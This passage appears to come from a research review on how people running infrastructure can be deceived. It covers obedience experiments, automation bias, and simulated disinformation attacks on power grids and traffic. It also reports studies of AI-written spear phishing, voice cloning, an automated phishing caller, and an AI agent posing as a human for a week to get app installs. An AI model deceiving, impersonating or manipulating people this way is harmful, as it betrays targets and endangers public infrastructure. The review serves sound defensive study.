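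The effect of the caller's name is harder to interpret. Nurses should have found an order from a doctor they knew more credible than one from a stranger. If so, the other two changes must have been strong enough to outweigh that effect. But a nurse who knows a doctor may notice that he does not sound like himself, or that he would never order such a dose. Neither study tested anything like a convincing voice clone of a real supervisor, which would remove the first clue but leave the second.

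Eleven years also passed between the two publications, and how nurses and doctors dealt with each other may have changed. Separating the effects of just the three deliberate changes would take eight versions of the call, one for each combination. With 20 nurses in each version, the researchers would have to deceive 160 people at work without their consent. According to Simply Psychology, a modern ethics committee would be unlikely to approve the original design without strict conditions. This probably helps explain why the question is still open.

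The many variations of Milgram's experiment provide some indirect evidence. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 versions with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% continued to the maximum shock. They found eight factors that influenced obedience, including how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how far he was from the participant, and whether a group pressed the participant to disobey. The effect of group pressure fits the idea that colleagues account for the different result with Rank and Jacobson's nurses. However, Milgram's participants were doing an unfamiliar task in an unfamiliar laboratory, and nobody had trained them to refuse.

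An operator on an ordinary day shift, who knows the equipment and has colleagues nearby, is more like the nurses in the 1977 study. Someone alone at night in a remote pumping station, working on a contractor's machine they have never opened, is closer to the nurses in the 1966 study. The same company can have staff in both positions, so a single compliance rate for its workforce would be of little use.

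### Wrong orders from someone in the room

Having colleagues nearby does not always stop staff from following a false order. Delaloye and colleagues (2020) ran a simulated emergency in which 48 hospital teams resuscitated a child. An actor playing a senior doctor ordered the wrong heart drug, and 24 of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members were poor at challenging each other and when the actor was more domineering.

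Members of these teams had colleagues with them, unlike Hofling's nurses, but still complied far more often than Rank and Jacobson's nurses did. This is probably because everyone on the team was under the same pressure from the same person, with a patient apparently dying in front of them. Rank and Jacobson's nurses could put the phone down and talk to colleagues. At a plant, a colleague who has not heard the caller may be a better check than one listening on the same line.

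In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021) studied the related problem of staying silent while a superior does something dangerous. They recruited respiratory therapy and paramedicine students to assist an actor playing a senior doctor, who repeatedly tried and failed to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. Although the students had practised speaking up for patient safety in a class about two weeks earlier, 21 of the 59 never challenged the doctor directly.

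That figure may exaggerate the students' passivity, because the researchers did not count questions or suggestions as challenges. This strict standard was reasonable, since a superior can easily dismiss a suggestion. In some sessions, an actress played the patient's distressed sister. The researchers expected the distraction to make students more obedient, but students in those sessions challenged the doctor more often. The sister's alarm may have made the danger harder to ignore, though the sample is too small to tell. The result still gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that stress always makes people easier to pressure.

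Stanford Health Care's *Patient Safety Lessons Learned* describes a real case from a Californian hospital, involving no deception, in which a doctor called out a dose ten times the normal amount for a patient with falling blood pressure. The nurse repeated the order back and gave the drug. The patient's blood pressure shot up, but there was no lasting harm. The doctor was new to that kind of work, believed the dose was right, and assumed the nurses would adjust it if necessary. Repeating an order aloud only checks that it was heard correctly, so it cannot catch a number that was wrong from the start and would not catch a false order at a plant.

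*A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* reports that nurses usually check a doctor's orders, often in pairs. On busy wards they sometimes skip the check and follow routine. Operators' checks are probably also least reliable when they are busy, and an attacker could wait for such a moment or create one by inventing an emergency.

### False readings in the cockpit

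For operators who work from a screen, a false reading may matter more than a false telephone call. Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes gave them wrong information or none at all.

In the best-known event, the display that reports engine faults showed a false fire message. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that would help them recognise a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

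Some pilots also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. The researchers called this "phantom memory", and it appeared again when they repeated the event with two-person crews. So after a real accident, an operator could sincerely describe readings that were never displayed, and investigators who relied on that account would look for the cause in the wrong place.

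The pilots had reason to treat the warning as real even if they were unsure of it, because an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while an unchecked fire can destroy it. Industrial operators face a similar choice when an alarm calls for a shutdown, and obeying a false one would normally cost only money. The experiment is weaker evidence about false readings that call for a dangerous action, because a cautious operator would then have reason not to obey them.

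Automation, as well as caution, seems to have played a part. In an experiment by other researchers, which Aviation Today also describes, 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. The pilots with paper checklists had to look at the instruments themselves, so they gathered evidence that the others skipped.

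### A computer that is wrong six times in a hundred

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a more controlled experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had a computer that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told those students that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

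Six times in the session, the computer recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six false recommendations, or about 65%. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

The computer also gave no prompt for six events that the gauges or the map showed plainly. Students with the computer missed 2.44 of these on average, about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Stuxnet kept operators from acting, so these missed events may be more relevant to sabotage of that kind than the false prompts are.

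The students underestimated the computer's accuracy but still followed its directions. The directions were correct 94% of the time, and the students put the figure at about 82%. These estimates don't fit the explanation that they trusted the computer too much. Checking takes effort each time, and a person who is busy with something else may not make that effort even when they know they should. A reminder to be sceptical changes what people believe about the computer but may do little to reduce the effort of checking.

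Overall, the students did better with the computer than without it. Those who had it handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for those who didn't. Taking away a plant's alarms to protect operators from false ones would likewise do more harm than good. The students had little at stake, since they took part for course credit and each gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whatever they did. An operator with years of training and more time to think might well do better.

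Skitka and her colleagues also tested whether a second crew member would prevent these errors. Pairs of students and pairs of professional pilots still made them, so a two-person rule may not help much when both people watch the same display.

In these experiments, participants could always find the correct information by looking. A capable attacker may falsify the gauges as well as the alarm, so the cockpit results apply mainly to clumsy or partial deception. An operator facing complete deception needs evidence from outside the system, such as a mechanical gauge or a report from somebody standing next to the equipment.

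People may keep following a machine even after watching it fail. In an emergency staged by Robinette and colleagues (2016), participants followed a robot that had already guided them poorly. The finding does not transfer easily to industry, because an operator usually knows the plant far better than a participant knows a building used for an experiment. It is more relevant to visitors and temporary contractors, who may have no better source of directions when an alarm sounds.

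### Professionals who follow wrong advice from language models

A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike an alarm, its advice comes with reasons, and the user can ask for more. Most experiments on professionals who receive bad advice from AI come from medicine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The share of cases in which their leading diagnosis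 was correct was also 18 points lower.

Both figures are averages over all six cases, three of which came with correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the drop on the other three was about twice as large, roughly 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no group working without the model, so it doesn't show how the misled doctors would have done unaided. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends less on how good GPT-4o was than on how doctors treat advice that appears to come from it.

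A study of radiologists reading breast X-rays found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 images, each with a suggested rating attributed to an AI product that did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
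|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers lost almost 37 points. Experience helped only when the suggestion was wrong, since all three groups did about equally well with correct ones. A manager who judged staff by their results while the system was working properly would see little difference between them. The study is also a fair model of a deception in which a source is reliable long enough to earn trust. But each suggestion was a category on a scale, and the radiologists could not question it. According to the review, fluent language might make people defer even more, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

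People also seem to defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. The review also describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were much less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Explanations did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust a wrong recommendation more. At a plant, checking a claim about a valve can mean sending someone on a long walk in protective clothing, so an operator is more tempted to accept the claim than a doctor who can reread the case.

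There is also evidence that professionals do not simply copy what a model tells them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The doctors evidently left some of its good advice unused, since deferring to it throughout should have raised their results towards its own. Because doctors can also follow a model when it is wrong, their problem seems to be more one of telling good advice from bad than of trusting AI blindly.

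A trial in real clinics had a similar result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that the doctors had not adopted the chatbot's output directly. The result is reassuring about everyday use, but the researchers did not plant errors. A doctor who usually thinks independently could still accept one dangerous recommendation, and comparing ordinary notes would be unlikely to reveal it.

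### Operators and falsified plant data

None of these experiments tested qualified plant operators. Skitka's project included a scenario study set in a nuclear power plant, which varied the source that identified a problem and the risk of acting on it. But choosing a response to a described situation is much easier than acting in a control room, and the nurses' answers to Hofling's questionnaire suggest that such choices may reveal little about what people would actually do.

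False data could reach an operator's screen in practice. Krause and colleagues explain that the two most common protocols for controlling power grids provide no way to confirm who sent a message or whether someone altered it on the way. A separate security standard would help, but grid companies usually do not implement it.

Grid operators can usually test a strange telephone instruction before following it, whereas Hofling's nurses had no safe way to test a double dose. A control room typically includes a server that calculates the effect of a change to the grid before anyone makes it. The server is less useful against falsified readings, because its calculation would start from those same readings.

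An experienced operator may also recognise a false reading because pressure, temperature and flow depend on each other, so one value may be impossible given the others. The students in Skitka's experiment could not reason like this because their gauges did not measure a real process. Procedures may help too if they require a second measurement before a risky step, but they can help the attacker when they prescribe a response to the false reading.

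Operators of nuclear plants already train on full simulators, so researchers could test much of this directly. They could give some crews a false instruction by telephone and others a false reading, and vary whether the crew has an independent gauge or a colleague outside the room to consult. The results would probably overstate how well crews resist deception in real plants, because crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, whereas Hofling's nurses thought they were working an ordinary night.

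## Surveys and simulations of deceiving many people at once

An attacker might cause a blackout by deceiving enough households into using electricity at the same time. No such attack seems to have been confirmed, and the evidence consists of surveys and computer models.

*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) examines a scenario in which households in Greater London receive false notices of an electricity discount that encourage them to shift consumption into the evening peak. The researchers asked people how they would respond and simulated how the notice would spread. This gave them a follow-through rate, the share of the whole population, including people who never received the notice, that does what it suggests. They then fed that rate into a model of the city's grid.

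The London model covers local power lines, not the balance of supply and demand across the whole grid. A line can overload if enough of the homes it serves use more power during the same evening, so people would not need to act with the split-second timing of hijacked devices.

### From survey answers to probabilities

The researchers surveyed 5,124 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a notice and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and how likely they were to forward the notice to friends.

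People may overstate what they would do, so the researchers converted each answer x into a probability in three ways: x/10 (linear), (x/10)² (squared) and (x/10)³ (cubic). For example, the cubic rule converts an answer of 5 out of 10 into a probability of 12.5%.

| Stated likelihood | Linear | Squared | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 10 | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 5 out of 10 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
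| 8 out of 10 | 80% | 64% | 51.2% |
| 10 out of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cubic rule heavily discounts lukewarm answers, but like the other two rules it counts everyone who answers 10 as certain to act, though someone can answer sincerely and then forget, or be out that evening. The rules also aren't based on observed behaviour. The researchers argue only that people who give higher answers are more likely to act, which would equally support a rule that cut every cubic figure to a tenth. The true response could therefore be well below their most cautious estimate.

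They then simulated forwarding in artificial social networks of a million people, giving each person the answers of a randomly chosen participant. Each recipient considered passing the notice to one, two or three friends. The simulation stopped after one round of forwarding, because an earlier study of a billion online sharing events found that most ended with the original broadcast or one step later. In one version, each copy of the notice a person received had a separate chance of persuading them. In another, people acted once a certain number of friends had sent it to them.

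When the notice first went to 30% of the population, between 9.4% and 26.8% of the population followed through. That is roughly one person for every three initially targeted at the low end, and nearly nine for every ten at the high end. Either would be a very good response to a genuine offer from a power company.

### A model of London's power lines

Detailed data on London's distribution grid are not public, for security reasons, so Raman and colleagues built a substitute from an online street map. They assumed that power lines run alongside roads and connected each building to one of nine substations. The model has 398,266 residential consumers, according to *Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a lecture by one of the researchers (Peng, 2021). This number is small for a city of about nine million people, partly because the model counts each building as one household.

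In the main scenario, a line switches off when

(peak demand under attack − normal peak demand) ÷ normal peak demand > 10%

Everything further along the line then loses power too, because the model's lines branch like a tree and electricity has no other path to those homes.

With electric cars in 15% of homes, a follow-through rate of 9.4% blacked out 5.6% of residents, and a rate of 26.8% blacked out all of them. The blackout grew about eighteenfold while follow-through roughly tripled, because a line carries extra load until it reaches its limit and then drops everyone it serves. Nobody has measured the response rate that determines whether the model city has scattered outages or a complete blackout, so the simulation is of little use as a forecast.

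The published paper makes more cautious assumptions about human behaviour than its first version, a preprint with the same title. In the preprint, Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2019) used only the linear rule, let the notice spread over several rounds, and found blackouts for 7.3% to 100% of residents. The published range is nearly the same, probably in part because it assumes that 30% of the population initially receives the notice, instead of 20%. The two estimates are not directly comparable because they assume different numbers of electric cars.

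### Spare capacity as protection

The assumption that lines can carry only 10% more than their normal peak matters at least as much as the survey. The researchers varied this assumption for a case in which 17% of people follow through and 20% of homes have electric cars.

| Spare capacity of the lines | Residents who lose power |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% |
| 15% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 1.4% |

A calculation with one invented figure shows why a few percentage points matter so much. Suppose each household that follows the notice adds 60% of an average household's peak demand. If 17% of homes follow it, the load on a line rises by 10.2% (0.17 × 0.6), just over a 10% limit. With a 15% limit, 25% of homes would have to follow it. Some short lines would still fail because they serve only a few houses, so the share that responds varies a lot by chance.

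The timing of investment has an even larger effect. If companies had not strengthened the model grid between 2020 and 2025, the whole grid would have blacked out if 5% of people had followed the notice. If companies had already prepared it by 2025 for the electric cars expected in 2030, the blackout would have reached fewer than 20% of residents even if everybody had followed the notice.

This is the most useful result in the paper because spare capacity works equally well against a crude message and a very persuasive one written by AI, however gullible people are. Raman and colleagues think educating consumers may be more realistic because upgrades are expensive. But power companies have to strengthen their lines for electric cars anyway, so they can get part of the protection by doing that work early.

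Outsiders can't tell how many real lines are as close to their limits as the model assumes. Raman and colleagues describe their main scenario as a heavily loaded grid, so it doesn't estimate the effect on an ordinary evening. The model also leaves out the power company's response. The researchers argue that generating more electricity would not help, since the lines are the bottleneck, and that deliberately disconnecting some customers might not spare homes, because companies usually protect hospitals and businesses first. Both points are reasonable, but controlled disconnection could still keep a local overload from becoming a citywide failure. *Threat from being Social* (Pan, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) includes controlled disconnection as a protection in a separate simulation of false price news, whose worst case assumes that operators do nothing.

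The London results also give only the share of homes that lose power, not how long they lose it. Lines switch off to protect themselves from overload, so such a blackout need not damage equipment. The danger to people would depend largely on how quickly engineers could restore power.

### Whether households would respond

The weak response to genuine offers gives some reason to doubt that false notices would sway many people. Pan and colleagues take the threat seriously, yet they report that electricity pricing programmes that did well in small trials with volunteers had consistently failed to scale up. In California, many customers did not know about the programmes and few took part. These offers came from companies the customers already dealt with, and a false notice would have to overcome the same inertia.

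Raman and colleagues are more optimistic about such programmes, and so more worried about the attack. They say that schemes encouraging people to change when they use power have worked, and that customers already enrolled would probably believe a false notice. Both accounts could be right if enrolled customers respond readily and most others don't. The risk to a city would then depend heavily on how many people had enrolled.

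The researchers considered a field experiment but rejected it because their notice contains no link, so they could not count clicks, and electricity meters would not show who had forwarded the message. A power company could still answer the more important question, how much a discount changes electricity use, without deceiving anyone. It could offer a genuine discount to randomly chosen homes and compare their meter readings with those of other homes. This trial would not measure forwarding, but it would replace the model's weakest number with a measured one.

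The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2020), in *Using Disinformation to Cause a Blackout*, wrote that he found the idea interesting but was not sure the attack was practical. He did not explain why. Grid engineers do not seem to have published a detailed rebuttal, or a replication using a power company's own data.

The survey also didn't test messages written by AI. Experiments on AI persuasion measure how people respond to such messages, but greater persuasiveness would solve only part of an attacker's problem here. Many people who believe a discount is real still ignore it, because saving a little money isn't worth rearranging their evening.

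### False traffic reports

Following a traffic warning takes much less effort. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) asked people how they would react to three kinds of false information. The table shows the share who rated their likelihood of acting on each at 6 or more out of 10.

| False information | Participants | Rated 6 or higher |
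|---|---|---|
| Text message about an accident | 3,301 | 89% |
| Road-closure sign | 1,000 | 97% |
| Text message about a shop sale | 1,000 | 50% |

The high figures for accidents and closures are unsurprising, because drivers lose little by obeying and could lose a good deal by ignoring a real warning. The airline crew near Melbourne who abandoned a landing on a false instruction were in the same position. The researchers simulated a wide range of follow-through rates rather than converting these answers into probabilities, which makes it easier to see how much the outcome depends on how many drivers comply.

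In their model of a day's traffic in Chicago, which includes more than five million journeys, false reports persuade some drivers to avoid ten stretches of road. When 25% of recipients follow the reports, about 1,100 journeys take at least an hour longer than normal. At 75%, about 29,300 do, or roughly 0.6% of all journeys. As in the London model, tripling the response increases the harm by far more than a factor of three.

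At 50% follow-through, most drivers' journey times changed little, while 9.28% of drivers were delayed and 7.33% arrived sooner. Some gained because the roads they used had become emptier. Closing a street can also improve traffic flow, an effect known as Braess's paradox. In a separate simulation of the false sale, the disruption stayed close to the shop, and journeys that never came within a kilometre of it were almost unaffected.

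The average journey in the model lasted 22.59 minutes, close to the 23.18 minutes calculated from a survey of American drivers. This suggests the model is realistic for an ordinary day, but it doesn't test how drivers behave when false reports are circulating. The simulated deception lasts 24 hours, whereas in reality the first people to drive down a supposedly blocked road would find it clear. The simulated drivers also take the shortest route and stay on it even when a jam forms. Real drivers can turn off the road, although navigation apps could send many of them down the same side street.

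As a defence, Waniek and colleagues propose that navigation apps ask nearby drivers to confirm a reported incident. Of the commonly used apps, only Waze offered this at the time, and it served about 11% of US users. Confirmation by nearby drivers is a form of out-of-band verification, provided that the attacker does not also control the confirming accounts.

The researchers ruled out a field experiment as unethical and unsafe because it would mean misleading many drivers. They modeled delay but did not estimate accidents or the effect on ambulances, so their results are evidence of disruption rather than physical injury.

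### Later models and the value of a quick correction

Later studies have mostly built more elaborate models instead of measuring behaviour. Jamalzadeh, Barker and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks*, treat a false message like an infectious disease and apply the idea to part of the electricity network in Los Angeles County. If S is the share of people who have not yet heard the message and I is the share acting on it, then I changes over time according to

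dI/dt = βSI − γI

Here β is the rate at which the message spreads, γ is the rate at which people see through it or lose interest, and S is the share of the population that hasn't heard it. The number of people acting on the message grows only while βS is greater than γ. With invented values of 0.6 for β and 0.3 for γ, it grows until half the population has heard the message. A correction that doubled γ to 0.6 at the outset would prevent any growth. The equation shows why early corrections are so valuable, but it takes β and γ as inputs, and nobody has measured them for a real attack on a grid.

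*Infrastructure System Performance under Weaponized Disinformation* (Barker, 2025) describes a similar model of false reports of station closures on the New York subway. In the model, people believe a report once a large enough share of their contacts spreads it. Lowering that share from 50% to 30% increased the added travel time by 340%, so much of the result again depended on an assumption about belief. Choosing a fairly small number of people to spread accurate information substantially reduced the harm.

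Some factories shift production to hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann, 2026) tested what would happen if an attacker falsified their price forecasts. When the changes were small enough to be hard for a person to notice, the factories kept about 90% of the financial benefit of shifting production. This result concerns the factories' costs and does not show how their altered schedules would affect the grid.

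Deceiving a whole city is very hard to keep secret, unlike deceiving one operator. Some recipients will work for the power company, and others will call it to ask about the discount. Peng describes an earlier model in which the company can broadcast a correction before people act. In that model, the attack was not worth attempting if the company detected it immediately and issued a believable correction, but late detection did not deter the attacker. A power company would therefore need to detect false messages within hours at most and already have a channel that its customers trust.

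## Experiments on AI persuasion and impersonation

Most experiments on AI and deception measure small acts, such as clicking a link or giving away part of a one-pound bonus, which researchers can count reliably without hurting anyone. Nobody seems to have tested whether an AI system can persuade people to do something they know is dangerous, so applying these results to facility operators requires some inference.

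### Emails written by AI

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 people recruited at and around universities, each randomly assigned to receive one kind. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The tool relied mostly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, language models that are now about two years old.

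| Kind of email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI and corrected by a person | 56% |

The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be explained by chance, but the tie between AI and the experts is much less certain. With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 73%, so either could be much more effective than the other. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they wrote a single message inviting everyone in their group to join a research project, while the AI wrote to each person about their own interests.

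Nobody warned the participants about phishing. They had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so they expected messages from strangers, which probably raised the click rates. But only 60 of the 101 either claimed the reward or clicked a link within a week, and some of the others may never have opened the email, which would have lowered the rates. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same number of participants and the same click rates, so its later date does not mean it tested newer models.

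A far larger experiment found much lower rates. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing-awareness training. Starting with only an email address, their tool read the first five search results for that address. Freely available language models then summarised the results and wrote the message.

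| Kind of email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

These recipients had not volunteered for a study and were handling their usual email, so 10% is probably a better guide to an ordinary workplace than 54%. It may be too low for a determined attacker, because the researchers deliberately avoided the strongest models and more thorough searches. People who wrote to each target individually did more than twice as well as the AI. This is consistent with the tie in the smaller study, where the experts sent everyone the same text.

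Generic emails did about equally badly whether a person or a language model wrote them, so fluent writing alone added little. The improvement came from researching the recipient. A worker trained to look for clumsy grammar would have missed the most effective messages.

The search found public information on only 3,310 of the recipients. Of these, people with a small or moderate amount clicked most often. Perhaps people with a large public profile are warier because more strangers approach them, or a longer profile gives the model more chances to get a detail wrong. Plant operators usually have less information about them online than academics do, but the result suggests that a little can be enough. A tool like this one would have no personal information to use for someone who does not appear online at all.

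Personalisation matters most when an attacker can only usefully write to a few people. If plant staff clicked at the same rates as this university's members, and each person decided independently, the chance of at least one click would be as follows.

| Kind of email | 5 recipients | 50 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 18% | 86% |
| Personalised by AI | 41% | 99% |
| Personalised by a person | 75% | Almost 100% |

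An attacker gains a lot from AI when the attack needs a click from one of the five engineers with access to the control system, but hardly needs it when any of fifty office accounts would do. Writing to the five engineers by hand would work even better and would take about three hours, because Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write each email. The advantage of AI is its low cost, three or four cents an email in both studies, and this advantage grows with the number of sites an attacker wants to try.

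Click rates for AI phishing vary too much between studies for a single figure to summarise them. Czybik and colleagues recount an experiment by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 recipients, in which AI-written emails that were not personalised drew clicks from more than 30% of people in some organisations, particularly smaller companies. In another experiment, by Bethany and colleagues, with 9,129 recipients at a university, AI-written messages that seemed to come from inside the organisation did as well as messages written by people. The recipients' workplace and the supposed sender may matter as much as the choice of model.

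Studies that avoid deceiving anyone measure something further from behaviour. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had participants rate how suspicious AI-written emails looked compared with real phishing emails, because sending the AI-written emails to their intended targets would raise ethical concerns. Such ratings are reasonable for comparing messages but weak as predictions of what people would do, given how badly the nurses who answered Hofling's questionnaire predicted obedience to a telephoned order.

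A click on a real phishing email can give an intruder a foothold in an office network, as the emails to Ukrainian grid companies did, but the intruder still has to get from there to the equipment. Clicking also takes only a second and feels like part of the job, so click rates don't measure how many people would follow an instruction to operate a valve.

### Cloned voices and automated calls

Many people treat a voice on the telephone as proof of identity. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) examined whether listeners mistake a clone for the person it imitates and whether they notice that it is synthetic. They concluded that listeners cannot be relied on to detect clones. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), summarizing the evidence, reports that even trained listeners do barely better than chance on short clips.

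ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, gave the researchers access to its service. Farid co-founded GetReal Labs, which develops ways to detect AI-generated material, so he has a commercial interest in the finding that people need help detecting it. This interest is a reason to seek independent replications, but not to dismiss the result.

An impersonator who calls a plant with a synthetic voice must convince the listener both that the voice is human and that it belongs to a particular person, such as the shift supervisor. Studies that report only whether people can tell real speech from synthetic speech don't measure the second. The often-repeated claim that three seconds of audio gives an "85% voice match", which also appears in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, refers to how closely the clone resembles the original voice, not to the percentage of listeners it fools.

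Judging clips also differs from answering a call. Participants who are asked whether a voice is synthetic have been warned that it might be, and can give the sound their full attention. An operator who answers the phone in a noisy control room has no such warning and is listening to what the caller wants. This suggests that workers would notice fewer clones than participants do. But operators may have heard their supervisor every day for years and, unlike someone listening to a recorded clip, can ask a question that only the supervisor could answer.

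A perfect voice clone would only make the caller seem familiar, which is not always enough to get an order followed. In the replication of Hofling's experiment, most nurses refused an order given in the name of a doctor they knew.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo et al., 2024) describes ViKing, a system that telephones people and tries to obtain sensitive information from them without human help. It combines commercial services for placing calls, recognising speech, generating replies and speaking them aloud. The researchers tested it on volunteers to study how effective, trustworthy and human it seemed, as well as what it cost.

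The study shows most convincingly that a small team could already build such a caller in 2024 from parts anyone can buy. The volunteers' behavior is less informative, because people who join a study generally assume that somebody has made sure it is safe. It is also easier to agree to give out information than to operate equipment. Giving out information can still have serious consequences, as it allegedly did at Clorox, where a help desk gave passwords to a caller it had not verified.

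There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI system uses a real supervisor's cloned voice to give an employee a live instruction. Researchers have studied voice likeness and conversational ability separately. A caller who combined them might do better than either result suggests, or worse if delays or odd answers exposed a voice that would have passed in a short recording.

### AI against expert persuaders

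The strongest evidence on persuasion in conversation comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, and preregistered them by publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to.

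The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many more points, on a scale from 0 to 100, the AI systems moved opinion than each human group did.

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
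| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, against AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they did not reliably become more persuasive.

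The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Held to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

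This matters for telephone calls, because an AI loses much of its speed when it has to speak. At a normal pace of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes two minutes to say, and few callers can hold a busy operator's attention that long. The experiment that slowed the AI down is therefore probably the better guide to a call. It suggests that an AI caller might be about as persuasive as a champion debater, which would still be alarming because an attacker can run many copies of the AI. However, the experiment used only typed messages, and people may be more persuasive when they speak.

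In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The 14.7 pence gap is better established than the ratio, which is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

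The share of participants who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts by people who were giving something anyway. An operator either opens a breaker or doesn't, so the 6-point difference is more relevant here than the tripling.

Most of the change in opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading limits the harm to public opinion but would do little to protect a plant, because an operator who acts during the call does the damage before the effect wears off.

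### A week of friendly messages

The Russian callers sometimes spent days with the people they deceived. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether AI could build trust over a similar period. Participants exchanged text messages with two partners every day for a week, believing that both were people. One was a person who had trained for six hours on romance scammers' tactics. The other was an AI agent that pretended to be a person, paused before replying and made small typing mistakes.

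On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages. Some described it as an unusually good listener.

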